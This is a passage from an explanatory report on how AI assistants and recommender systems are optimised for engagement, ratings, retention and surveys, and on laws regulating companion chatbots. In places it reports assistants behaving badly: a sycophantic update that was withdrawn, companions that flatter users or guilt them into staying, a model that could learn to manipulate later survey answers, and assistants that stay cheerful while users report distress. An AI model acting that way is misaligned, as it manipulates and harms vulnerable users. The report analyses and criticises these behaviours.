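Ratings are clearly better than minutes in the first two cases, which probably cover a large part of what people use assistants for. A user who is stuck can say so in a rating, whereas the minutes they spend stuck can be mistaken for enthusiasm. But a company has minutes for every user and ratings only from those who give them. Ratings can also be too generous, as they were when students rated their own ChatGPT conversations.

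People also usually rate a response within seconds or minutes, before they have sent the message, taken the medicine or sat the exam. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such ratings treats people's immediate preferences as a reliable guide to what will benefit them later. Relief, convenience and feeling understood are immediate, so ratings reflect them. A loss of skill or a neglected friendship may take months to appear, and could result from many conversations, none of which deserved a bad rating.

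Denton and colleagues argue from other people's research, and they accept that training is only one cause of such harms. The harms are also more serious in some uses than in others. A person who wants a spreadsheet formula can test it immediately, so the company can learn most of what it needs to know from a quick rating.

A company might try to avoid these errors by requiring a new version to do well on both engagement and ratings. This would help with the user who is stuck, because a bad rating would indicate that the session was long because the user was struggling. It would help much less with the user who wants to hear that a quarrel was somebody else's fault, since flattery raised both the rating and the intention to return.

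## Which measures follow benefit better than engagement does?

A company that trusts neither time spent nor ratings can look at whether users still return months later, how good its content is, what users say about particular items, and how users fared afterward. Social and video platforms have used the first three measures for years, and their experiments also provide the best argument for using engagement as a measure.

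### The case for engagement, and what retention misses

People use a feed more when the platform ranks it by predicted engagement than when it shows the newest posts first. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, say that several platforms also found lower retention in experiments lasting months or years.

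Retention is more persuasive evidence of benefit than minutes spent, because it's easier to trick someone into one click than into a year of visits. Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's authors, argues in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who keep returning to a product for months or years are getting something out of it.

The public data cover only time spent and posts seen, so the claim about retention rests mainly on what platform staff told the workshop. The normal feeds also used many signals besides predicted engagement, including quality scores, so their results can't be attributed to engagement alone. These other signals may explain why the share of content from untrustworthy sources was larger in the chronological feeds, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

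The kind of engagement a company counts also matters. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Workshop participants thought actions that take more effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were generally better for retention than a quick like. But people on X often reply to posts that conflict with their values, so an action that keeps them coming back may not benefit them.

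At best, retention shows that people choose the product over the alternatives they have. That is fairly good evidence of benefit for a music service, because listeners know what they enjoy and can easily switch. It is much weaker evidence for a student who stays on TikTok because everyone else does, or for someone whose health anxiety brings them back every evening. Retention also counts people as failures when they leave because they have recovered.

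### Quality scores can take years to pay off

A single video rarely determines whether someone will still be using an app next month, so platforms also want faster signals about each item. One is a quality score, which rates an item as good or bad regardless of who sees it. For example, a platform might train a model to recognise clickbait.

Facebook tested the value of its quality scores by switching some off for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube found a similar reversal when it showed people fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

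A launch test lasting a week or two would have shown an effect in the wrong direction in both cases. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix that it's hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement, which gives staff a personal reason not to wait. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in their workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality score significantly increase long-term retention. But those two cases are only two examples of a reversal, and participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run.

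Quality scores depend on someone's definition of quality, which is more controversial for political news than for clickbait. Looking at who engages with an item, as well as how many people do, can reduce this problem. An internal Facebook study found that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that attracted only one side. Mixed engagement is also harder to manipulate than a simple count, because a campaign would need convincing support from both sides.

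Platforms can also learn from buttons that let people remove a post. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used removals to predict which posts people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. This supports Shirali's suggestion that platforms should give people an easy way to object. However, some users report or block posts to hurt an opponent, so platforms may have to limit how much any one person's objections count.

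### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a small random sample of people about something they have just seen. It then trains a model on their answers to predict how anyone would answer about any item, and adds the prediction to the ranking score.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a version that Meta tested on a large video feed. It asks how likely people are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. The model then predicts the probability of a positive answer. A video gets a fixed boost if this probability is above 0.76. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls:

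Penalty = β × (0.38 − predicted probability)

The table shows how this can change a ranking, using invented scores, a boost of 0.05 and a β of 0.5:

| Video | Original score | Predicted probability | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The video that originally came first is now last. The system leaves video B's score alone because the prediction is too uncertain.

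In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using such surveys in ranking improved retention, though several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with it. Companies have since published some. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports an A/B test with over 10 million users in which the ranking considered how well people said videos matched their interests. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-day test by the Chinese video company Kuaishou in two parts of its service. The test of the return question lasted 14 days.

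| Test | What the survey asked about | Return visits | Engagement | Users' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Match with interests | Rose | +5.2% overall | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Likelihood of returning for similar posts | Sessions per user +0.03% | Likes +0.17%, skips −0.19% | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the video | Seven-day retention measure +0.04% | Watch time +0.46% and +0.56% | "Satisfied" +0.5% and +0.9%, "dissatisfied" −1.1% and −0.7% |

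The retention gains are tiny. If each person opens an app 100 times in two weeks, a 0.03% rise means one extra visit for every 33 people. The gains in users' verdicts are larger, and the tests suggest that a platform can show people more of what they say they like without losing engagement. But companies are more likely to publish successes, and one or two weeks may be too short to reveal a reversal like those at Facebook and YouTube. None of these tests measured wellbeing or any other benefit outside the app.

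The choice of question also matters. Bakhshi and colleagues tested how well answers to three questions helped predict whether someone would return the next day. With only behavioural and background data, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth people's time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

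This is good evidence that the return question measures return visits, but not that it measures benefit better than the other two. It could even be a reason for concern, because people's judgement of whether a video was worth watching added almost nothing to the model's prediction of whether they would come back. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention may end up with another measure of retention.

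The predictions also rely heavily on engagement data. Both of Meta's models use the ranking system's existing predictions of what people will do, such as whether they will like a video. The models learn from survey answers which of those actions go with a good experience. But if two videos produce the same behaviour and differ only in whether people regret watching them, the model may not distinguish them. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. The Facebook Reels model does better than the rules it replaced, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as matching someone's interests still don't match them.

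### Who answers the survey?

Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on under 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In ordinary training, millions of clicks and minutes of viewing would outweigh these few answers, so Li and colleagues train a separate branch of the model on them. This branch learns from pairs of videos in which one received a better survey answer than the other. A further training step moves the main ranking towards the same order.

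Low response rates are a problem mainly when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users, half of whom are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied users answer but only 2% of the dissatisfied users do, the company gets 20 positive answers and 10 negative ones, and concludes that two-thirds of its users are satisfied.

Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, based on characteristics such as age, region and past activity. The correction works if young people answer less often than older people, but not if annoyed people answer less often than contented people of the same age, because the company can't see who is annoyed.

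The timing of a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so it misses those who disliked the video and left sooner. Meta's return question appears at random, even after people skip a video.

Survey answers also depend on wording. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that it's hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different results from asking whether it would make people angry. A company could try different questions until the answers support what it already wanted to do. Random surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate than likes, because outsiders can't choose when to vote. But an honest answer can still conflict with other people's interests, as when Twitter users asked for fewer posts from the other political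 side.

### Learning from when people return

Some methods avoid surveys and infer value from later behaviour. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits and ignore how long each visit lasts. They assume that every visit makes further visits more likely for a while, and that the effect of gripping content fades faster than the effect of useful content. The rate at which someone opens the app is then:

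Rate = μ + the sum, over past visits, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here μ is the person's basic rate of visits and s is the time since each past visit. Each visit directly causes an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, which is faster than the usefulness effect's rate, β₂.

In the main simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is measured in days, 63% of the visits caused by impulse happen within six hours, compared with 22% of those caused by usefulness. After a day, 2% of the impulsive visits and 37% of the useful ones are still to come. In this model, judging an assistant by returns within six hours, as the Meta tool described by Li, Nath and colleagues does, would favour gripping content. Later returns would be much more informative.

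Agarwal and colleagues prove that a system with enough data can separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds and the content is varied enough. The proof also requires that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real recommenders constantly adjust to past visits. The method has worked on simulated users who behave as the model assumes, which doesn't show that it would work on real ones.

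The assumption that impulse fades quickly is also doubtful. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, and their results suggest that habits can last for weeks. This method could mistake such a habit for lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive use.

Spotify has applied a related idea to podcasts. Suppose it recommends two new shows to 100 people each. Thirty people try the first show and listen on two days each over the next 60 days, for 60 days of listening in total. Only 15 try the second, but they listen on 12 days each, for a total of 180. The first show looks twice as successful on the first day, but the second leads to three times as many days of listening. If Spotify waited 60 days to measure this, the shows would no longer be new.

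*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify avoids waiting 60 days to judge a new show. A model learns from older shows how early listening relates to listening over 60 days. For each new show, it starts with a wide range of plausible 60-day results and narrows the range as each day's data arrive. The system then draws a random value from each show's range and recommends the show with the highest value. This gives uncertain shows a chance to be recommended, while those that are clearly doing badly are soon dropped. In an A/B test, the method beat one that didn't use this gradual feedback, and it is now a core part of Spotify's recommender.

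Pinterest has tried measuring a more specific kind of return by tracking whether people go back to items they saved. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), using this signal improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. Someone who reopens a saved recipe is probably about to cook it, which is better evidence of benefit than opening the app. But people may also keep reopening a picture of a sofa because they can't decide whether to buy it.

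Sixty days of listening is a sensible target for podcasts because people mostly benefit while they listen. But all these methods still ultimately measure use, so they would fail where returning is the problem. If a health assistant used Spotify's method, a person who asked about the same headache every day for 60 days would count as the best possible result.

### Asking again a week later

An assistant could instead follow up with a random sample of its users after a week or a month, or test the outcome directly. The table gives some possibilities:

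| Use | Later question | Outcome test | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Did you have to redo it? | Does it pass tests the assistant never saw? | Tests may miss faults |
| Learning | Can you still do this alone? | An exam without AI | A tutor may drill exam questions |
| Health question | Did you see a doctor, and what did they say? | Comparison with the diagnosis | Leaves out people who never saw one |
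| Advice on a quarrel | Are you glad you did what you did? | Few good options | People defend their past choices |
| Companionship | How lonely were you last week? | Contact with other people | People who left may not answer |

Asking people again later should catch some harms that immediate ratings miss, such as regret about sending a message that an assistant wrote. Later questions are less useful if people never discover that an answer was wrong, so for health advice it's better to ask what the doctor said than whether the advice was good. Researchers have used many of these measures in trials, but the launch decisions that OpenAI and Meta have described depend mostly on faster ones.

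One reason is the number of answers needed. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, a company needs this many answers for each version:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300

If 2% of people respond, a company has to survey about 315,000 users of each version. The companies with the largest assistants could do this occasionally, but a small company couldn't. Narrower questions need fewer responses if a change affects the answers more. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but quite difficult to improve their general wellbeing.

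Repeated surveys also depend on people's willingness to keep answering. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research platform that surveys news readers on a rotating schedule, with only one question per topic to keep the surveys short. Its researchers were still investigating whether they needed to reward readers for answering.

A more serious bias arises if a company surveys only its current users. Suppose 100 people try a companion app, and 40 of them score 50 on a loneliness scale, where higher scores mean more loneliness, while the other 60 score 70. With version A, the 40 make friends, drop to 30 and leave the app, while the rest stay as lonely as before. With version B, nobody changes and nobody leaves. Version A's remaining users average 70, compared with 62 for version B, so version B looks better. But everyone who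 started with version A averages 54. To avoid this error, the company has to decide at the start whom to survey and follow up with the people who leave.

A company also has to compare randomly assigned versions, because most sore throats get better whatever an assistant says. If it trains a model on people's later answers, the model could learn to influence those answers, for example by reassuring people that they made the right choice. Outcome tests are harder to influence this way, but they cover less of what people want from an assistant. Both measures are too slow for choosing between hundreds of versions. A company could still collect them in a few dozen A/B tests a year and use the results to check its faster measures.

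## Which objectives should an assistant be allowed to optimise?

Return visits may be a good way to choose between podcasts and a bad way to choose between replies to someone who is worried about a headache. This suggests that permission to optimise a measure should depend on its proxy validity in the domain concerned. That is an argument about what companies should do, not a finding, and it rests on three claims:

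- Users gain only if the changes that raise a measure also raise benefit.
- The evidence that they do is much stronger in some domains than in others.
- The company should have to produce this evidence, because users can't run the experiments themselves.

The third claim is a value judgement, and someone who thinks people's willingness to use a product is enough to justify it will reject the claim. "Allowed" could mean allowed by law or by a company's own rules. The argument applies to both, but legislators need more confidence than companies do, because a bad law affects every company and is harder to reverse.

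### Four uses of a measure

Banning a measure outright would usually be a mistake, since it can be useful without being a target.

| Use | What the company does | Evidence it needs first | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Keeps the versions that raise the measure | Many A/B tests in the same domain in which changes that raised the measure also raised benefit, including for vulnerable users | Listening over 60 days, for podcasts |
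| One input with limits | Gives the measure a capped weight alongside others | The measure and benefit usually rise together, and other measures catch the known exceptions | Monthly retention, for everyday tasks |
| Monitor only | Watches the measure but never uses it to choose a version | The measure reveals faults | Minutes of practice, for a tutor |
| Warning sign | Investigates when the measure rises | A rise could plausibly indicate harm | Messages after a goodbye, for a companion |

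Perhaps no engagement measure today fully meets the standard for an optimisation target. Even Spotify's podcast experiment measured listening rather than benefit. But a company could reasonably accept weaker evidence for podcasts, because the worst likely result is that a listener is bored for an hour.

Capping how much engagement counts towards an objective makes it safer to include, because engagement seems to be least reliable as a measure of user benefit at the extremes. For example, a company could give a new version of its assistant no extra credit for raising retention by more than 1%, and refuse to launch any version that lowers task success. A companion that raised retention by 5% by making people feel guilty would then get credit for only 1%.

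It is hard to use a measure only for monitoring. If managers see it in every launch review, or staff bonuses depend on it, it will influence which versions the company keeps. A measure needs the least evidence when it serves as a warning sign, since a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

### How much confidence is enough?

Suppose that a change brings each user a gain of G if the measure is valid, and a loss of L if it isn't. If p is the probability that the measure is valid, the change is worth making on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

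p > L/(G + L)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the company needs to be just over 50% confident that a change will help. That threshold rises to 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 99% if it is 99 times the gain. The same evidence could therefore justify changing a playlist but not changing how an assistant talks about medication.

Users' vulnerability increases L, because an isolated or ill person often has less to fall back on when something goes wrong. It can also lower p, because when people can't judge an answer or find it hard to stop, their behaviour reveals less about how much they benefit.

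If a company can undo any harm, a small A/B test is an easy way to gather evidence. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, but it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. Where harm may be permanent, a company should look for problems before the A/B test, for instance with simulated conversations and expert reviewers.

### A launch that helps 98% of users

Suppose that a company tests a version of its assistant that is warmer and asks more follow-up questions. Return visits rise by 3%, from 10 per user per month to 10.3. These invented numbers show what could lie behind the rise, with benefit measured on a 100-point scale:

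| Group | Share of users | Monthly visits before | Monthly visits after | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98% | 10 | 10.2 | +0.5 |
| Small group | 2% | 10 | 15.2 | −20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 10 | 10.3 | +0.09 |

The average change in benefit is 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.09, so both averages favour a launch. But if the assistant has 10 million users, 200,000 of them end up 20 points worse off. They also account for about a third of the extra visits, because they come back much more often.

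The company wouldn't find the problem in a survey if it compared only average scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change is 0.0045 standard deviations, far too small to detect. The company would probably conclude that the new version made no difference to wellbeing.

The loss within the small group is a full standard deviation, so the company could easily detect the loss if it knew which group to examine. It would need only about 16 answers per version from people in that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. A random sample of 800 people per version would include about 16 people from the group.

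However, the company has to define the group by something it knew before the test, such as earlier signs of isolation, because the new version may change how people behave. It should also choose a few groups in advance, because if it checks 40 groups that the change doesn't affect, about two will show a significant difference by chance.

If the company doesn't know who is at risk, it can survey the same people before and after, and compare how many get much worse. Suppose that 5% of users report a fall of at least 20 points with the old version and 7% with the new one. About 2,200 answers per version would be enough to detect this difference. Both calculations assume that people who are getting worse answer surveys as often as everyone else, which is doubtful. The company could also look, without a survey, for users whose visits had jumped from 10 to 15.

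Even someone who simply adds up gains and losses should hesitate to launch. The total turns negative if the small group is more than about 2.4% of users instead of 2%, and a company is unlikely to know the figure that precisely. Many people would also reject the idea that 40 trivial gains can outweigh one serious loss. It seems sensible to hold back the launch, find out which change causes the harm and test a version without it.

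The pattern is at least plausible, since the survey of Character.AI users found a similar difference between isolated people and users overall, though that finding is only correlational.

### When homework turns into distress

A podcast app rarely handles anything except podcasts. But someone may ask an assistant for help with quadratic equations, mention half an hour later that they are going to fail the year, and then say that they can't see the point of going on. Extra time might be a good sign during the algebra, but not at the end. The company records one session length and one return visit for the whole conversation, so training on either measure would reward the replies in both parts equally.

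Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. They cite press reports in which people told an assistant about growing distress or lost sleep, and the assistant stayed just as enthusiastic. The reports are evidence that this happens, but they don't measure how often.

One proposal is to monitor the whole conversation for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. The assistant could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help, before suggesting outside support.

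Using a different objective for each domain requires a classifier that recognises when the domain has changed. If an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day and 1% of them involve distress, a classifier that misses 10% of those will apply the wrong objective to 100,000 conversations a day.

If the classifier also wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, it will produce 4.95 million false alarms a day. Only about 15% of the conversations it flags will involve distress, and many people who wanted help with an unrelated task, such as a spreadsheet, will be asked about their feelings. The company could make the classifier more sensitive to reduce misses, but that would normally increase false alarms.

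The classifier may also miss the same people repeatedly. If its errors were independent, it would miss all three of a person's distressed conversations only once in 1,000 cases. But it could easily miss every conversation with someone who hides distress behind jokes, or who writes in a language it handles badly.

The alternative is to use one cautious objective in every domain, such as never selecting versions for minutes or return visits. This avoids the classifier's errors but gives up whatever the domain-specific objectives would have gained. In the example, those gains come from the 94 million ordinary conversations that the classifier gets right each day. The cautious objective is better only if the harm from the average missed case is more than about 940 times the benefit gained in an ordinary conversation. That could be true if a few of the missed cases end in suicide, but not if the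 usual result is a slightly longer bad mood.

Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. Some rules, such as not making people feel guilty for leaving, make sense in every domain and so need no classifier. Beyond those, a company could use engagement as a target only in products that do one thing, and at most as a limited input in a general assistant.

### Objections to limits

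Limits can look paternalistic, because it isn't obvious why a company or a legislature should know better than an adult who wants to talk to an assistant until two in the morning. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed a bill restricting children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Legislature, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for a future with AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

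Restricting what a company optimises doesn't restrict what users do. An adult can still talk to an assistant until two in the morning, but the company can't choose a version because it keeps more people up that late. A cap on session length interferes with people's choices much more. This argument is weaker if the company optimises for wellbeing instead, because it then has to decide what wellbeing consists of. People's choices are also evidence of what benefits them, and for something like music they may be better evidence than a survey.

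Free products also depend on the advertising revenue that longer use brings in. If limits forced a company to charge for its assistant, people who couldn't afford it would lose something valuable. This is a good objection to banning engagement measures, but a weaker one to restricting them, since the company could still give retention some weight.

Limiting what an assistant may optimise could cost a company considerable revenue, though. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, for example, users saw fewer ads. A company that was alone in accepting such a loss might be overtaken by less careful rivals, which is a reason to apply the same limits to every company.

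Another objection is that wellbeing measures are too slow and noisy to replace engagement, and that collecting them could invade people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that companies already optimise for proxies that can shape people's lives, and nobody audits the effects. They propose optional follow-up surveys that collect as little data as possible.

That is a good reason to collect the data, but it doesn't show that a company should train on the results. Goodhart's law applies to survey answers too. A noisy measure is probably safer as a veto, so that a clear fall in wellbeing blocks a launch even if return visits rise.

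Anderson and colleagues would go further, and describe three training signals in order of cost:

1. Score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
2. Train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out.
3. Compare whole conversations by their later results, such as whether users regretted what they did.

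The aim is to catch harms that ratings of single replies miss. For example, weeks of reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour can delay an honest look at the situation. The third signal is the most direct, but it requires gathering results over time. The first is easy to collect, but researchers would still have to show that it predicts how people's lives go.

A company could avoid some of these problems by letting users choose the objective. Anderson and colleagues propose a choice of three roles: a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that thinks with the user, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. Companies would disclose what each role optimises for. People's immediate preferences would remain a reasonable objective for tasks such as coding.

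They don't test such a mode, so its effects are unknown. People might use it, since most participants in the time-limit experiment chose to restrict their own use. But someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was all the other person's fault may never choose the coach. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels would still influence people's choices.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes the related complaint that new European proposals leave too much of the work to users. A choice of modes therefore can't replace minimum standards for the default mode. To find out whether the coach helps, a company could offer it to a random half of its users and compare everyone in that half, including those who declined it, with the other half.

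### What the law regulates

Legislators have mostly regulated features and warnings, and have had much less to do with objectives:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main rules on engagement | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 act | In force, but a later act removes its rules for minors | Reminder to take a break every three hours, for known minors | Warnings |
| California, 2026 act | Most rules start in July 2027 | Default time limits for minors, and limits on flattery and on discouraging breaks | Features and behaviour |
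| New York, existing companion law | In force | Reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human | Warnings |
| New York, 2026 act | Starts in January 2027 | Twelve banned features for minors, one of which concerns optimising engagement | Mostly behaviour, and objectives in part |
| China, 2026 measures | In force since July 2026 | No designing services to induce addiction or replace social contact | The aims of design, features and warnings |
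| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Option to switch off addictive features | Features |

California's first act, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell known minors that they are talking to an AI. New York's existing law requires a similar protocol, and the state's attorney general enforces it (WSHU, 2025). Under either law, a company can optimise for minutes of use as long as it gives the required warnings.

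The second California act, known as Adam's Law, goes further by requiring companies to limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and to turn off push notifications, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change these settings. Newsom signed the act after vetoing the earlier bill.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return frequently or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". These rules address some of the tactics researchers found in companion apps' replies to users who say goodbye. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give all users these protections. Larger companies will need independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots.

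Adam's Law removes the 2025 act's rules for minors, apparently from January 2027, but its own main protections don't start until July. California may therefore go six months with neither the old reminders nor the new limits.

Of US laws, New York's new one comes closest to regulating an assistant's objective. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans outputs for minors that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". This covers only chatbot outputs that override the guardrails, so a company could apparently still choose the system prompt that produced the most return visits if the resulting replies stayed within them. The rule may also be weak against a company with few guardrails, although the law separately bans flattery, emotional appeals and encouraging secrecy.

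The New York law covers general assistants as well as companions. It exempts tools for research or technical help only if they can't respond on other topics, so an assistant that could go from helping with homework to discussing a user's distress doesn't qualify for this exemption. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

China's rules focus more directly on what a service is designed to do. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not design such services to induce addiction, control users' psychology or replace real social contact. They must also let people leave promptly, without prolonging the conversation, and show people with signs of dependence a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. A company that trained a companion to maximise minutes might break the rule on addiction,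 but the measures don't appear to ban any particular training signal.

The measures exclude work assistants, question-answering and educational services, unless they provide ongoing emotional interaction. It's unclear how that applies to a general assistant that some people use for company. The measures' own fines are also small, at most about $30,000.

According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act, which is not yet law, would let users disable features such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission expects the measures to prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time.

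The proposed Digital Fairness Act, together with the proposed KIDS Act, would put the term "addictive design" into the operative provisions of EU legislation for the first time (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described the proposal in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the final rules could be quite different.
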